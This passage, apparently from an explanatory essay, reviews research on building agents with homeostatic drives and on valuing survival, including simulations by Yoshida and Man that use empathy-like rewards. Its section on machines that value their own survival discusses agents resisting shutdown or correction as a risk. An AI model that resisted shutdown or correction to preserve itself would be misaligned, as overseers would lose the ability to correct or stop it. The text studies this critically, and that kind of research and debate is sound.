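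Drive reduction alone poorly describes the behavior that evolution produced. Singh and colleagues cite experiments in which hungry rats explored unfamiliar spaces instead of eating, and monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Exploring does not reduce an animal's current deficits, but what the animal learns may keep it alive later.

For a machine, usefulness takes the place of reproduction. A firefighting robot that won't enter a burning building may last for years without saving anyone. The designer can put a value on the robot's survival, but somebody still has to decide how much risk it should take to save the people inside.

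### Machines that value their own survival

Several of these researchers think it could be dangerous to succeed in building agents that try to survive. Man and colleagues end their paper by asking of robots optimised for self-preservation, "what could possibly go wrong?" Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist might resist being shut down or corrected. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world might be even more dangerous, and that agents which share human vulnerability may be easier to understand and correct. They offer no evidence for either claim.

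Man and colleagues suggest empathy as a remedy, so that a machine with interests of its own also responds to the interests of others. Yoshida and Man tested a version of this in simulations, the simplest of which had one agent with food that it could eat or pass to a hungry partner. When the first agent's reward depended only on its own drive, it rarely shared, even if it could observe that the partner was starving. When they added half of the partner's drive to the agent's own, the agent shared often and both survived.

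In a larger version, the agent had to carry the food and judge the partner's state from its expressions. Pairs lasted about 350 steps if the agent only observed its partner, roughly the time an unfed partner takes to starve. They lasted more than 2,600 steps if the agent had learned to read the expressions and its drive also included the partner's.

The result is evidence against the idea that an agent will start to care for others simply because it can tell that they are in need. But it is weaker evidence about agents that value survival. The simulation ended for both agents when either one starved, so a reward for each step survived would have given the agent a selfish reason to keep its partner alive. The reward for drive reduction gave it no such reason, because an agent on target when the simulation ends has nothing left to gain.

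A selfish reason of that kind would last only as long as the agent needed its partner. The added drive is more dependable in this respect, but Yoshida and Man wrote it into the reward themselves. Because it covers only the partner's energy, it gives an agent a reason to feed its partner but not to let the partner switch the agent off.
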